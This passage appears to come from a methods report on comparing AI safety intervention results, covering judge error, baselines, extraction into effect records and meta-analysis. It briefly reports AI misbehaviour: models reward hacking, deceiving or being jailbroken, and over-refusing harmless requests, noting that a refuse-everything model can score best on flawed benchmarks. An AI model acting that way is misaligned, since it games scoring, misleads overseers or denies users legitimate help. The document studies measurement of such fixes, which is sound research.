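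Chouldechova and colleagues cite evidence that a judge's accuracy differs between real models. In an earlier paper, two different judges often mistook a distinctive safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for harm, but rarely made this mistake with other models. In the same paper, a rule-based judge gave Claude Haiku a rate of 24% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 40%, while a language-model judge gave Haiku 64% and Sonnet 36%. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the judge's accuracy separately for each model. For an intervention, that means labelling some answers from before it and some from after it.

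*Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge that caught only about a fifth of the defect patterns in AI agents handling customer transactions. It argues that a near-zero rate from such a judge is no evidence about the true rate, which is correct if nobody has measured the judge's sensitivity. But if the sensitivity were known to be 0.2 and the judge flagged none of 500 answers, the true rate would probably be below 3%.

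### Prompts, models and settings

Two papers may start from different untreated baselines even if both use the same number of attempts and a perfect judge. Chouldechova and colleagues discuss a set of 160 prompts on which untreated models had single-try rates from 31% to 52%. A perfect intervention would lower the rate by 31 percentage points on one of these models and by 52 on another. Papers also test different model versions, which are often out of date, and many papers don't state the settings they used.

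Some of the high baselines came from prompts that were not harmful. One prompt asked how the subscription model of adult websites works. Of the ten prompts on political activities, one clearly asked for something OpenAI's policy prohibited, seven were borderline and two were clearly acceptable.

Harmless prompts in a benchmark meant to contain only harmful ones can reverse the ranking of interventions. Suppose 30% of the prompts are harmless, and a model answers all of those and 10% of the harmful ones. Its measured rate of harmful answers is 37%. Training that stops only the truly harmful answers lowers this rate to 30%, a reduction of 19%. Training that makes the model refuse everything lowers it to 0%, a reduction of 100%.

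Comparing types of harm has a similar problem. A model may comply with more prompts about fraud than about hate speech only because the fraud prompts were easier. The comparison would make sense if both sets were samples of what users ask, though it would then describe typical use rather than how vulnerable the model is in general.

Tests that involve a conversation have even more settings to match. In *When No Benchmark Exists*, Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026) used one model as an auditor to question the model under test and another as a judge to score the conversation from 0 to 100. On a scale from 0 to 1, they estimated the effect on the score as 0.52 for the model under test, 0.28 for the auditor and 0.25 for the judge (these values need not add up to 1). If the same judge scores two models, subtracting one score from the other cancels much of the judge's leniency or strictness.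 The auditor's influence does not cancel in the same way. Gautam and colleagues therefore treat a score as valid only for a fixed set of scenarios, scoring rules, auditor, judge and sampling settings.

They also found that a single run of a safety-trained model was typically 8.3 points away from its average over ten runs, compared with 0.9 points for an average over nine runs. The 0.9-point figure understates how much averages vary between sets of runs, because the nine runs were among the ten. If the runs are independent and roughly normally distributed, the averages of two separate sets of ten runs would typically differ by about 4 points. That is close to the smallest differences between models that Gautam and colleagues want to interpret, about 5 points.

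### The share of the gap closed

One response to unequal baselines is to divide each improvement by the room there was to improve. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, did this for ten kinds of misbehaviour. If a perfect score is 1, the share of the gap that a method closes on benchmark $b$ is

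$$\text{closed}(b) = \frac{\text{score}_b - \text{baseline}_b}{1 - \text{baseline}_b}$$

On benchmark A, safe answers rise from 80% to 92%, a gain of 12 of the 20 points needed to reach 100%, or 60%. This equals the relative reduction in harmful answers, as it always does when the score is the share of safe answers. The measure therefore has the same strengths and weaknesses as a relative reduction, and neither shows the starting rate.

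Chen and colleagues used it to test whether AI agents could develop safety training methods. For each kind of misbehaviour, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They proposed methods, trained a small open model for about 30 minutes per method, and used the scores to choose what to try next. Each kind of misbehaviour had three to five benchmarks, and a method's overall score was the geometric mean of the shares closed. For benchmarks A and B in the invented paper, that would be $\sqrt{0.60 \times 0.083}$, or 22%, while the ordinary average would be 34%. A method that left any benchmark at or below its baseline scored zero.

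The share of the gap that the agents' best methods closed ranged from 26% for sycophancy to 96% for reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored). For all ten kinds, the top-scoring method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen, so the improvements did not come only from optimising for the known benchmarks.

For a human comparison, Chen and colleagues recruited 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety. These researchers had up to eight hours per idea and submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the ten kinds of misbehaviour. The team implemented each idea and trained the model three times with different random seeds. After an average of 6.4 hours, the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. On jailbreaks, for example, it closed 67% of the gap, compared with 10% for the best human idea, and on sycophancy it closed 26%,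 compared with 12%.

Chen and colleagues say this is not a direct comparison. The researchers submitted their ideas without seeing any scores and could not revise them, while the agents could revise theirs many times. The agents' result was also the highest of about 150 noisy scores. If 150 equally good methods had scores with a standard error of 5 points, the highest score would be about 13 points too high. Luck of that size could explain much of the agents' 14-point lead on sycophancy, but not their 57-point lead on jailbreaks. A fairer test would let the researchers revise their ideas using the same amount of computing, then retest the best method from each group on new questions.

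The measure makes results easier to compare when the same model has different baselines on different benchmarks, and the geometric mean prevents a large gain on one benchmark from hiding a failure on another. But it doesn't show which kinds of misbehaviour are easier to fix, because the study used different models for different kinds and chose models with plenty of room to improve. It also doesn't correct for the number of attempts per prompt or for judge error. The 60% on benchmark A would still fall to 37% with either ten attempts per prompt or the judge whose sensitivity and specificity are 0.9.

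The share of the gap to a perfect score that training closes is also measured less precisely when the baseline is high. With 200 independent test questions before and after training, its standard error is about 10 percentage points at a baseline of 50% and about 30 at a baseline of 90%.

The measure also leaves out side effects, which Chen and colleagues checked separately. The PDF's abstract says that the methods improve safety "while preserving general capability", but the web version says "largely preserving", which is more accurate. According to its appendix, Chen and colleagues could detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. Instruction-following scores fell for all ten reported methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them.

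A higher share closed did not always mean a safer model, either. In simulated conversations designed to provoke deception, a method with a barely positive score raised the model's harm rating to 8.1 out of 10, from 7.5 with no training. The top-ranked method's harm rating was 5.7, about the same as the 5.4 for a method from the middle of the ranking.

In later experiments, the agents tried to fix ten kinds of misbehaviour at once in larger models. Chen and colleagues had to change the scoring formula, because under the old one the whole score would have been zero if any one kind had not improved. The best accepted method scored 21.6 on a model with 32 billion parameters and 38.7 on one with 72 billion. These scores cannot be compared with the earlier percentages, and Chen and colleagues caution against comparing them with each other, since each is relative to its own model's baseline.

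Chen and colleagues rejected the method with the highest score on the 32-billion-parameter model (48.0) because it made the model refuse more harmless requests. The method's average rating for unnecessary refusals was 1.9 on a scale from 1 to 10, above the limit of about 1.02.

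## Extracting results from papers into structured records

To compare two safety results, a reader needs details such as the number of tries per prompt, the judge and the type of baseline. Authors often report the result in a table, the judge in an appendix and the exact prompt only in the code. Extraction gathers these details into one effect record per comparison, so readers can interpret the result without searching the paper again or relying on its abstract.

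### The fields of an effect record

The table below lists 13 fields and fills them in for one result of the invented paper, the fall in harmful compliance on benchmark A. This requires a few extra details about the paper. The authors trained the model once and drew one answer per prompt. They checked their judge against human labels but did not publish its error rates.

| Field | What the coder enters | Record 1 |
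|---|---|---|
| Paper and version | Title, date, version, and other versions of the same study | Invented paper, first preprint |
| Intervention | Method, training data and settings | Refusal training on examples of declined requests |
| Model | Exact version and sampling settings | Invented model, version 1, default settings |
| Outcome and direction | Benchmark, tries per prompt, and whether lower or higher is better | Harmful compliance on A, one try; lower is better |
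| Baseline type | Untreated, simple, earlier method or random control, with the text of any prompt | Untreated |
| Baseline value | Rate and count | 20% (100 of 500) |
| Treated value | Rate and count | 8% (40 of 500) |
| Sample size | Prompts, answers per prompt, training runs, and how the authors chose among runs | 500 prompts, one answer each, one run |
| Uncertainty | Interval or standard error, and which variation it covers | ±4.2 points across prompts (coder's calculation); across training runs: not measured |
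| Judge | Person, program or model, with its error rates | Language model; error rates: not reported |
| Side effects | Links to records of other outcomes | Record 3 |
| Location | Page, table and row, with the exact words or cell | Results table, first row |
| Read from | Abstract, text, table or figure | Table |

The paper makes three more comparisons. In the fields left out here, their entries match record 1.

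| Field | Record 2 | Record 3 | Record 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome and direction | Harmful compliance on B; lower is better | Wrongful refusals; lower is better | Harmful compliance on A; lower is better |
| Baseline type | Untreated | Untreated | Simple: one-line safety instruction |
| Baseline value | 12% | 5% | 9% (45 of 500) |
| Treated value | 11% | 14% | 8% (40 of 500) |
| Sample size | Number of prompts: not found | Number of requests: not found | 500 prompts |
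| Uncertainty across prompts | Not found | Not found | ±3.5 points (coder's calculation) |
| Side effects | Record 3 | This is the side effect | Wrongful refusals under the instruction: not found |
| Location | Results table, second row | Results table, third row | Page 7, second paragraph |
| Read from | Table | Table | Text |

Some of these fields prevent mistakes. Without the direction, software could treat a rise in safe answers from 80% to 92% as harm. A value that a coder reads off a bar chart may be wrong by a percentage point, which is as large as the effect in record 4.

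The version field prevents double counting. *AUTOSYNTHESIS* (Taherinezhad, Maier and colleagues, 2026) presents a system of language-model agents that finds studies, extracts their results and pools them. In a test on the persuasiveness of AI-written messages, the system listed three experiments from each of two papers by Bai with slightly different titles. Both groups of experiments cover a smoking ban, an assault weapons ban and a set of several policies. They appear to be the same experiments in two versions of one paper. If so, the system missed the duplication because it removes duplicates by title, and three experiments supplied six of the 20 effects in the analysis.

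### Three codes for missing values

A coder who can't fill in a field should record why.

| Code | When to use it | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Not measured | The authors state or confirm that they did not measure it | Run the experiment |
| Not reported | The authors measured it but did not publish the value | Ask for the value and consider selective reporting |
| Not found | The coder found neither the value nor any sign of whether the authors measured it | Have someone else look, then ask the authors |

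Many databases have only one code for all three. Park, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Help Uncover Insights about LLMs?*, built a database of language-model test results called LLMEvalDB, in which "xx" stands for any missing value. Of its 18,127 records, 9,081 lack the number of worked examples in the prompt and 5,489 lack the prompting method. Park and colleagues suggest that the missing settings were probably the defaults. This may often be right, but "xx" could also stand for an unusual setting that a paper left out by mistake.

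A single code for missing data hides more when it is applied to baselines. Suppose that 20 of 100 papers on safety training include a simple prompting baseline. In 45 of the other 80, the researchers never tested one. In 10, they tested one but left out the result, and in the remaining 25 the coder can't tell. With separate codes, the database shows that at least 45 comparisons don't exist and that 10 results may be missing because they were unwelcome. With one code, all 80 look like ordinary gaps. An analyst would probably drop them and compare training with prompting in only the 20 papers that include the baseline, where the researchers may have reported it because their method beat it.

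A missing baseline can also leave no blank field to notice, because a comparison that nobody made produces no record. The reviewers therefore have to list the comparisons they expect before they start. If they expect an untreated baseline and a simple baseline for each outcome, the invented paper should have six records for its three outcomes. It has only four, so the coder adds records for the two missing comparisons with the one-line instruction, one on benchmark B and one on wrongful refusals, and enters "not found" as the baseline value in both.

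Coders also use these codes wrongly. *EviStreams* (Kosuri, Bhosale and colleagues, 2026) used language models to extract data from 125 medical studies and examined 1,003 disagreements between the models' entries and those of earlier human reviewers. In 63 cases, the model had entered "not reported" for a value stated plainly in the paper. In 27% of the disagreements, the human entry was wrong, blank or falsely marked "not reported". A false "not reported" is worse than an ordinary gap because it wrongly attributes an omission to the paper's authors. Coders should therefore list the places they searched, including appendices and code.

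### From protocol to finished record

Before they see the results, reviewers write a protocol that defines the question, the fields, the expected comparisons and the rules for awkward cases. For example, if a paper gives five training runs, the protocol might require coders to record the mean and the spread instead of the best run. Reviewers should then try the form on a few papers, because fields that seem obvious are often ambiguous. In EviStreams, one rule requires the model to give the number of patients analysed, not the number enrolled. A safety review would need a similar rule about whether to count prompts that researchers later excluded as ambiguous.

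The search determines which papers can enter the review. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026), a survey of 210 benchmarks, searched titles and abstracts from major conferences for words such as "safety", "alignment", "fairness", "bias", "privacy" and "adversarial". Its reviewers then read the abstracts to remove irrelevant papers. This is a reasonable way to find benchmarks across a broad field, but it could miss many papers on interventions. For example, it would miss the invented paper if its title were "Refusal training for language models", because neither that title nor the abstract ("60% fewer harmful answers") contains any of the search terms. A simple check is to list 20 relevant papers in advance and see how many the search finds.

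The survey's reviewers stopped coding when further benchmarks showed no new patterns. This works for a catalogue of methods, but a review of effects needs every eligible paper or a random sample of them, because the tenth paper on refusal training may add no new idea and still report a very different effect.

During screening, two people decide which papers qualify based on the intervention and the comparison, never on the result. If the abstract doesn't settle this, they read the full text. Two people then independently extract the data from each paper. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Systematic Literature Review of Disease Spread Models* (2026) reports that in an earlier review of 536 papers on COVID-19 simulations, human reviewers agreed only 74% of the time on average, even after training on the form, and the extraction took about a year.

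Double extraction catches errors because two people working separately rarely make the same mistake. If each independently gets 10% of entries wrong, both are wrong on only 1% of entries. Nearly all the other errors show up as disagreements, which an adjudicator settles by checking the paper.

A language model can weaken this safeguard if both reviewers start from its answers. In EviStreams, the reviewers can't see each other's entries, but both see the model's. Suppose the model gets 10% of entries wrong and each reviewer independently overlooks half of those errors. Both will accept the same wrong value in 2.5% of entries, and the adjudicator will see no disagreement in those entries. False "not reported" entries are probably the hardest to catch. A reviewer can check a number against its quoted source in seconds, but has to search the whole paper to find a value the model missed. Having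 one reviewer work without the model's answers would avoid most of this problem, but would save less time.

Adjudicators should keep the original entries as well as the final one, as EviStreams does. The record then shows which fields cause the most disagreement, and those fields usually need clearer definitions.

The last step is to write to the authors about values that are still missing. Specific questions, such as "Did you test the one-line instruction on benchmark B, and how many prompts did the model comply with?", are easiest to answer. The coder may then be able to fill in the value or change "not found" to "not measured". The coder should mark any value that came from the authors, since readers can't check it against the paper. Authors may be more likely to reply when the answer makes their method look good, so this step can introduce some selection bias.

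### How well language models extract results

Tan and D'Souza (2026) ran the most detailed test of where models fail, in *Diagnosing Structural Failures in LLM-Based Evidence Extraction for Meta-Analysis*. They tested GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-VL, a large open-weight model, on 52 papers from five fields, including medicine, agriculture and civil engineering. The tasks ranged from finding a single fact to extracting a complete result.

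They scored the answers by F1, which combines precision $P$ (the share of extracted items that are correct) with recall $R$ (the share of the correct items that the model extracted):

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

A perfect score is 1. The scores below are averages over both models and over two ways of presenting the papers, one at a time and all together.

| Task | Closest part of an effect record | F1 |
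|---|---|---|
| Country of the study | None | 0.72 |
| Sample size | Sample size | 0.70 |
| Dependent variables | Outcome | 0.42 |
| Independent variables | Intervention | 0.37 |
| Pairs of independent and dependent variables | Intervention and outcome together | 0.26 |
| Pairs with the statistical method | The same, with the method of analysis | 0.21 |
| Pairs with the method, conditions and effect size | A nearly complete record | 0.00 |

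The models could often find the parts of a result but not combine them correctly. In 15.5% of the 4,430 wrong answers in the last three tasks, they paired the right two variables but assigned them the wrong roles. A similar mistake in an effect record would swap the baseline and treated values, turning the fall from 20% to 8% into a rise from 8% to 20%.

When Tan and D'Souza presented papers one at a time, 21.6% of the wrong answers in the last two tasks combined a correct pair of variables with a method, condition or effect size from another analysis in the same paper. In the invented paper, a model might combine the treated value from benchmark A (8%) with the baseline from B (12%) and record a fall of 4 points that nobody measured. An agent in the AutoSynthesis system checks whether each extracted number appears in the paper. This should catch invented numbers, but it would miss this error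 because both numbers appear in the paper. To catch it, the agent would also have to check the row and column labels.

Small errors also accumulated when the models had to summarise several papers. In one task, they counted the papers in a field that had a sample size above 100. They were right only 20% of the time, although their F1 for the underlying extraction was 0.66.

The score of 0.00 probably makes the models look worse than they are. An answer counted as correct only if every field matched, including the description of the conditions, and only one person prepared the correct answers. Tan and D'Souza also report recall on this task of 0.45 for papers with few results and 0.32 for papers with many. With recall that high, F1 could round to 0.00 only if fewer than about one in 400 extracted results were correct, so the recall figures may come from a looser matching rule. Tan and D'Souza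 give the length of all the papers in a field as about 20,000 tokens, or roughly 2,000 per paper, which is far too short for full articles. Either the figure is a misprint or the models did not receive most of the text.

Kosuri and colleagues got much better results, with F1 between 0.74 and 0.90 on four sets of medical studies. They used newer models and more detailed instructions, and they scored each field separately. Many records can contain errors even when the scores for single fields are high. If a model gets each of the 13 fields in an effect record right 90% of the time, and its errors are independent, only about 25% of its records will be entirely correct. *OpenExtract* (Achterberg, van Dijk and colleagues, 2026) reports precision and recall above 0.8 on a review in digital health. If those scores are also for single entries, the share of entirely correct records could be much lower.

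Switching among the three leading models in EviStreams changed F1 by about 0.05 at most, but the field definitions sometimes mattered far more. On a form about diagnostic tests for oral cancer, Claude's score fell from 0.724 to 0.247 when Kosuri and colleagues removed the hints, rules and examples and left only a description of each field. The median gain from the fuller definitions was only 0.014. In a safety review, careful definitions would probably help most with the fields that depend most on convention, such as the baseline type and the number of tries.

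Tan and D'Souza's results also suggest that models extract data more accurately when given one paper at a time. When the models received all the papers in a field together, overall F1 fell from 0.35 to 0.18 for Qwen3-VL and from 0.28 to 0.24 for GPT-5.2. Splitting the work further is less clearly useful. EviStreams first identifies the rows of a results table and then fills in each row separately, but this process was not consistently more accurate than a single well-written prompt.

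### When extraction errors reach the conclusion

AutoSynthesis shows how such differences can affect the answer to a research question. Taherinezhad and colleagues asked it whether messages written by language models persuade people better than other messages, mostly written by humans. A run took about half an hour and cost about $1.50. The system found 28 candidate papers and used eight, including five of the seven papers that human experts used in their review of the same question.

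The system estimated an effect of 0.143 (95% interval 0.059 to 0.226), while the experts had estimated 0.020 (−0.048 to 0.093). Both figures are Hedges' g, the difference between two groups in standard deviations. Taherinezhad and colleagues consider the results broadly similar because they differ by less than 0.20, a tolerance taken from earlier work on reanalysis. But that tolerance is ten times the experts' estimate, and any result between −0.18 and 0.22 would have counted as similar. The conclusions also differ, since the system found language models more persuasive and the experts found no clear difference.

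Taherinezhad and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to the choice of studies. That can't explain all of it, because the two reviews also differed on individual results. The correlation was 0.69 for the seven effects that appeared in both, but this estimate is very uncertain with so few effects.

People who test these tools rarely report how they guarded against overly favourable results. *Large language models for systematic reviews were reported to perform well* (Lai, Sousa-Pinto and colleagues, June 2026) assessed 229 studies that used language models for review work, covering 440 tasks. The studies averaged 0.52 out of 1 for completeness of reporting, but only 0.30 for details of the model and 0.12 for the protocol.

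A basic safeguard is to set aside the test papers before adjusting the prompt, so that researchers can't keep changing it until it works on those particular papers. Researchers reported doing this for only one of the 440 tasks. Some teams may have done it without mentioning it, so this report would label most of the other entries "not found" rather than "not measured". In EviStreams, Kosuri and colleagues refined the field definitions on papers from the same collections they later used for scoring, and they acknowledge that performance on a new review without such tuning is untested.

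*PRISMA-LLM* (Zabaleta and Lin, 2026) proposes a reporting standard for reviews that use these tools, to supplement PRISMA, the usual reporting guideline for systematic reviews. The standard is based on 888 papers about automating reviews. Among those published since 2023, 38% of the papers about software products reported no evaluation, compared with 9.3% of the papers about language models. Of 118 language-model papers with an entirely positive overall assessment, 52% still mentioned that the tool fell short of the reliability or performance its task required.

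Under the first of the standard's three layers, every review would describe the system, its task, its inputs and outputs, the human oversight, the evaluation and any failures. The second layer adds technical details that depend on which of five levels the workflow belongs to, ranging from ready-made software to groups of cooperating agents. A review that used a language model to fill in the schema above would be at the third level, so it would also disclose the model, prompts, settings, schema and any later processing.

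Under the third layer, evaluation should be stronger when errors could change the evidence, however simple the tool is. This seems right for effect records, because a single prompt that extracts baseline values without human checks can distort the evidence more than an elaborate system that only helps with drafting. Zabaleta and Lin intend the standard to make a workflow visible, not to certify its accuracy.

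### Existing collections

A database released in 2026 contains close to 4,000 AI safety papers, focusing on those written since 2020. Its creator began with about 350 papers that Claude had found, directly or through existing lists. The creator then collected roughly 8,000 papers that cited at least three of these, and Claude read about 3,000 that it confidently classified as safety research. For each paper, the database stores a summary, tags, authors and year. Claude also scored the papers for novelty, applicability and computing requirements, but the creator advises against relying heavily on these scores.

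The database was built to help people find relevant papers and datasets, and it seems useful for that. Its citation method favours work connected to the first 350 papers and underrepresents research published only as blog posts. A high applicability score doesn't show that a method worked. Reviewers could use the database as one source when searching for interventions, but they would still have to extract the effects and baselines themselves.

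LLMEvalDB is closer to a collection of effect records because it stores numbers. Park and colleagues searched the source files of machine-learning papers from 2023 and 2024 for tables with results for four models: GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.0 Pro. A language model extracted each score along with its metric, the model, the dataset and any subset of it, the prompting method and the number of examples in the prompt. The whole process took a day and cost less than $500. Park and colleagues estimate that experts would have needed about 350 hours to annotate the same 2,694 tables.

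Two doctoral students checked 40 records. The score was correct in 98.8% of cases and the model in 100%, but the prompting method was correct in only 86.3%. A safety instruction would appear under the prompting method, so the least reliable field matters most for simple baselines. The students checked only records that the system had produced, so these figures don't measure how many results it missed.

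The database has no field for a baseline, but an analyst can sometimes reconstruct one. Park and colleagues compared step-by-step prompting with direct prompting by matching records from the same table that had the same model, dataset, metric and number of examples. Comparing the prompts within one paper avoids many of the problems of comparing results across papers. Their results agreed with an earlier manual analysis, which found that step-by-step prompting helps mainly with mathematics and symbolic reasoning.

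The same approach could work for safety instructions, and Park and colleagues label some of the datasets as safety tests. It would not work for refusal training or unlearning, because they excluded fine-tuned models to avoid differences between fine-tuning methods that would make comparisons across studies much harder. A database of safety interventions would have to record those differences.

No public dataset seems to store the effects of safety interventions together with their baselines, but building one by hand would be manageable. The conference classification described earlier lists 656 papers on alignment training and safeguards. Park and colleagues measured an average extraction time of 7 minutes and 50 seconds per table. At that rate, if each paper had three relevant tables, one round of extraction would take about 260 hours and double extraction about 510. The real figure would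 be higher, perhaps several times higher, because their experts recorded fewer fields, already knew which tables to read, and did not have to work out whether a missing baseline was unmeasured, unreported or hard to find.

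## Combining the records: meta-analysis and its alternatives

Reviewers who have effect records from several papers need a rule for drawing a conclusion from them. The simplest is vote counting, which means counting the papers that report success. Reviewers can do this from the abstracts alone, but it can give the wrong answer even when all the results are reported honestly.

### Why vote counting misleads

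Suppose a safety method really lowers harmful compliance by 2 percentage points, and 20 teams test it, each with a standard error of 2 points. Each team has a 17% chance of finding a statistically significant reduction (3.9 points or more). Typically three or four of the 20 papers will report a significant improvement, so a reviewer counting votes would conclude that the method usually fails. More papers don't help, because with 200 papers the expected vote is still about 34 to 166. But the average of the 20 results would have a standard error of 0.45 points, which is small enough to detect a 2-point effect easily.

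Counting the direction of each result works better than counting which results are significant. Each team has an 84% chance of finding some reduction, so about 17 of the 20 papers would report one. If the method did nothing, a split at least that uneven would occur only 0.3% of the time. But this count treats a 1-point reduction the same as a 12-point reduction, and if teams with unwelcome results don't publish, every published paper can report a reduction even when the method is useless.

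### Fixed-effect and random-effects averages

A meta-analysis averages the effects themselves. Suppose three papers on refusal training report that harmful compliance changed by −12, −4 and −1 points relative to the untreated model, each with a standard error of 2. Paper 1 is the invented paper from earlier sections, with its result on benchmark A. Vote counting would record two significant successes and one failure.

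The fixed-effect model assumes that all the papers estimate the same true effect and differ only through sampling error. It weights each effect $y_i$ by its precision, where $s_i$ is the standard error:

$$\hat\mu = \frac{\sum w_i y_i}{\sum w_i}, \qquad w_i = \frac{1}{s_i^2}, \qquad \text{SE}(\hat\mu) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\sum w_i}}$$

The three weights are equal, so the mean is −17/3, or −5.7 points. Its standard error is 1.15, and the 95% interval runs from about −7.9 to −3.4.

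The assumption of one true effect looks wrong for these papers. Reviewers can check it by comparing the spread of the results with the spread that sampling error alone would produce:

$$Q = \sum w_i (y_i - \hat\mu)^2, \qquad I^2 = \frac{Q - (k-1)}{Q}$$

If all $k$ papers had the same true effect, $Q$ would be about $k-1$. Here $k-1$ is 2 and $Q$ is 16.2. $I^2$ estimates the share of the variation between results that is due to real differences (heterogeneity) rather than sampling error, and here it is 88%.

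The random-effects model allows the true effect to vary between papers, with variance $\tau^2$. Each weight becomes $1/(s_i^2 + \tau^2)$. When the standard errors are equal, a common estimate of $\tau^2$ is the variance of the observed results minus the sampling variance, which here is 32.3 − 4 = 28.3. The mean is still −5.7, but its standard error rises to 3.3 and the interval runs from about −12.1 to 0.8.

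The same three results therefore give a clear reduction under one model and an inconclusive result under the other. The fixed-effect interval is a reasonable answer to a narrow question, the average effect in these three experiments. The random-effects interval is about the average over the wider range of models and training sets that the papers are supposed to represent. Someone who wants to use refusal training on a new model faces still more uncertainty, because the effect on that model can differ from the average. Even if the estimate of $\tau^2$ were exactly right, a 95% range for the effect on a new model would be

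$$-5.7 \pm 1.96\sqrt{28.3 + 3.3^2} \approx -18 \text{ to } 7 \text{ points}$$

Three papers are also far too few to estimate $\tau$ well. The estimate is 5.3 points, with a 95% interval of about 2 to 36. A common adjustment for small numbers of studies replaces the 1.96 in the random-effects interval with 4.30, which widens the interval for the average to between −19.8 and 8.5.

Knowing why the papers disagree would be more useful. Perhaps the untreated model in paper 3 complied with very few prompts. Three papers are too few to tell, since they probably differ in a dozen ways, any of which could explain the disagreement. Paper 1's result is still good evidence about the model and benchmark it used, regardless of the average.

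$I^2$ is a share, so it doesn't show how large the differences are. If the standard errors were 5 points instead of 2 and the true effects varied just as much, $I^2$ would be about 53%. $\tau$ is easier to interpret because it is in percentage points.

### What an average does with missing papers

Suppose a fourth team found no change, again with a standard error of 2, and didn't publish. Including its result would move the mean from −5.7 to about −4.3, and including six such results would move it to −1.9. Neither model can correct for results that reviewers don't have.

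The random-effects model can make selective publication more harmful because it gives more weight to small studies, which selective publication tends to exaggerate the most. Suppose a large study finds a 1-point reduction with a standard error of 0.5, and a small study finds a 12-point reduction with a standard error of 4. The fixed-effect mean is −1.2, because the small study gets less than 2% of the weight. The random-effects mean is −5.8, because the estimated heterogeneity is much larger than either study's sampling variance and the small study gets 43% of the weight. When the two means differ this much, reviewers should report both and explain the difference.

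### Records that are not independent

The formulas so far assume that each record is a separate piece of evidence. But papers often report results on several benchmarks, and different papers often use the same benchmarks and models. Suppose paper 1 breaks its result down into ten types of harm and reports a 12-point reduction for each, with a standard error of 2. If reviewers enter all ten records alongside the single results from papers 2 and 3, the fixed-effect mean becomes −10.4 with an interval of about ±1.1. The average almost doubles and looks very precise only because one team reported its results in more detail.

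Reviewers can avoid this by taking one record per paper, as long as they choose the rule before they see the results. They can also average the records within each paper. A multilevel model uses all the records and estimates how much they vary within and between papers. For record $i$ in paper $j$,

$$y_{ij} = \mu + u_j + v_{ij} + e_{ij}$$

where $u_j$ is the amount by which paper $j$ as a whole differs from the overall mean, $v_{ij}$ is the further difference for one record, and $e_{ij}$ is sampling error. If papers differ much more than the records within them, ten records from one paper count for little more than one, and the mean in this example returns to about −5.7.

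The basic multilevel model still assumes that sampling errors are independent, but they are correlated when several treated models share one untreated baseline. Reviewers then have to supply the correlation or use standard errors that allow for it.

A meta-analysis needs separate terms for benchmarks and models that appear in many papers. Suppose the effect of refusal training varies between benchmarks with a standard deviation of 4 points, and 30 papers all use benchmark A. Together they may measure the effect on A very precisely, but the average effect over other benchmarks is still uncertain by about ±8 points, and more papers on A would not reduce that uncertainty.

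Taherinezhad and colleagues' automated review of persuasion pooled 20 effects from only eight studies, with an $I^2$ of 88.3%. If the analysis treated the 20 effects as independent, its interval is too narrow, even setting aside the apparent duplicates.

### Comparing methods that were never tested together

Many papers compare their method only with the untreated model, so reviewers may have to compare the method with a prompt indirectly. If one paper finds a change of −12 points for refusal training and another finds −11 for a safety prompt, each against an untreated model and with a standard error of 2, the difference is

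$$-12 - (-11) = -1, \qquad \text{SE} = \sqrt{2^2 + 2^2} \approx 2.8$$

The 95% interval for the indirect comparison runs from about −6.5 to 4.5, or ±5.5. The direct comparison in the invented paper gave the same 1-point difference with an interval of ±3.5, so the indirect comparison is less precise.

It also depends on the two untreated baselines being similar. Suppose compliance fell from 20% to 8% in the training paper and from 12% to 1% in the prompting paper. Training lowered compliance by 1 point more, but it removed only 60% of the harmful answers, while the prompt removed 92%. If the prompt had the same relative effect on the model from the training paper, compliance would fall to under 2%, clearly better than the 8% from training. The prompt might not have that effect, but the results in the two papers don't rule it out.

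A network meta-analysis combines direct and indirect comparisons among several methods. When both kinds are available for the same pair of methods, reviewers can check whether they agree. If authors report a comparison with a prompt mainly when their own method wins, the direct comparisons should favour that method more than the indirect ones. Differences between baselines could also produce this pattern.

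### Step-by-step prompting in 110 papers

*To CoT or not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin and colleagues, 2024), a large synthesis from general machine learning, shows how much reviewers can learn from comparisons within papers. It studied chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to reason step by step before it answers. The researchers took 4,642 papers from three 2024 conferences, kept the 516 that mentioned the technique at least twice, and found 110 that compared it with asking for the answer directly. They used only comparisons on the same model and dataset, which gave 1,218 pairs of scores on 264 datasets.

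They then averaged the results within each paper and type of task, so that a paper with many comparisons couldn't dominate. Step-by-step prompting added 14.2 points on symbolic tasks, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks, the average score was 56.8 with step-by-step prompting and 56.1 without it. A single average across all tasks would have hidden how much the gain varied by type of task.

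They included papers even if the comparison was not the main subject. This probably reduces bias from selective reporting, since authors have less reason to drop a result that their argument doesn't depend on. Reviewers of safety methods could similarly collect results for refusal training from papers that use it only as a baseline. Those results could be biased against refusal training, though, if authors tuned it less carefully than their own methods.

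When a paper tested several prompts, Sprague and colleagues compared the best step-by-step prompt with the best direct-answer prompt. That is fair if the researchers tried equally many of each, but researchers studying reasoning may well have tried more step-by-step prompts. The comparison would then somewhat exaggerate the gains from step-by-step prompting, which makes the finding of only a tiny gain on other tasks more convincing.

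The meta-analysis doesn't describe weighting the papers by precision, so a test with 100 questions may have counted as much as one with 10,000. The same researchers also ran their own experiments, with 14 models and 20 datasets, and found a broadly similar ordering of gains across types of question. The gain was under 1 point on commonsense questions, but it was 27.6 points on mathematics, more than twice the average from the literature. The meta-analysis was therefore more reliable about where the technique helps than about how much it helps.

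They also found a likely reason why the gain varied within MMLU, a large benchmark of exam questions. As much as 95% of the total gain came from questions where an equals sign appeared in the question or the model's output. An analyst with only one average score per paper couldn't find this explanation, which is another reason to publish results for individual prompts.

### AI assistance for programmers

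A more conventional meta-analysis, from research on software development, includes a formal assessment of study quality. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) combined 23 studies that compared programming with and without AI assistance. Fourteen of these studies measured productivity and provided 16 effects. The table gives the effects as Hedges' g, in standard deviations.

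| Productivity results | Number of effects | Hedges' g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 16 | 0.33 | 0.09 to 0.58 |
| Laboratory | 7 | 0.73 | – |
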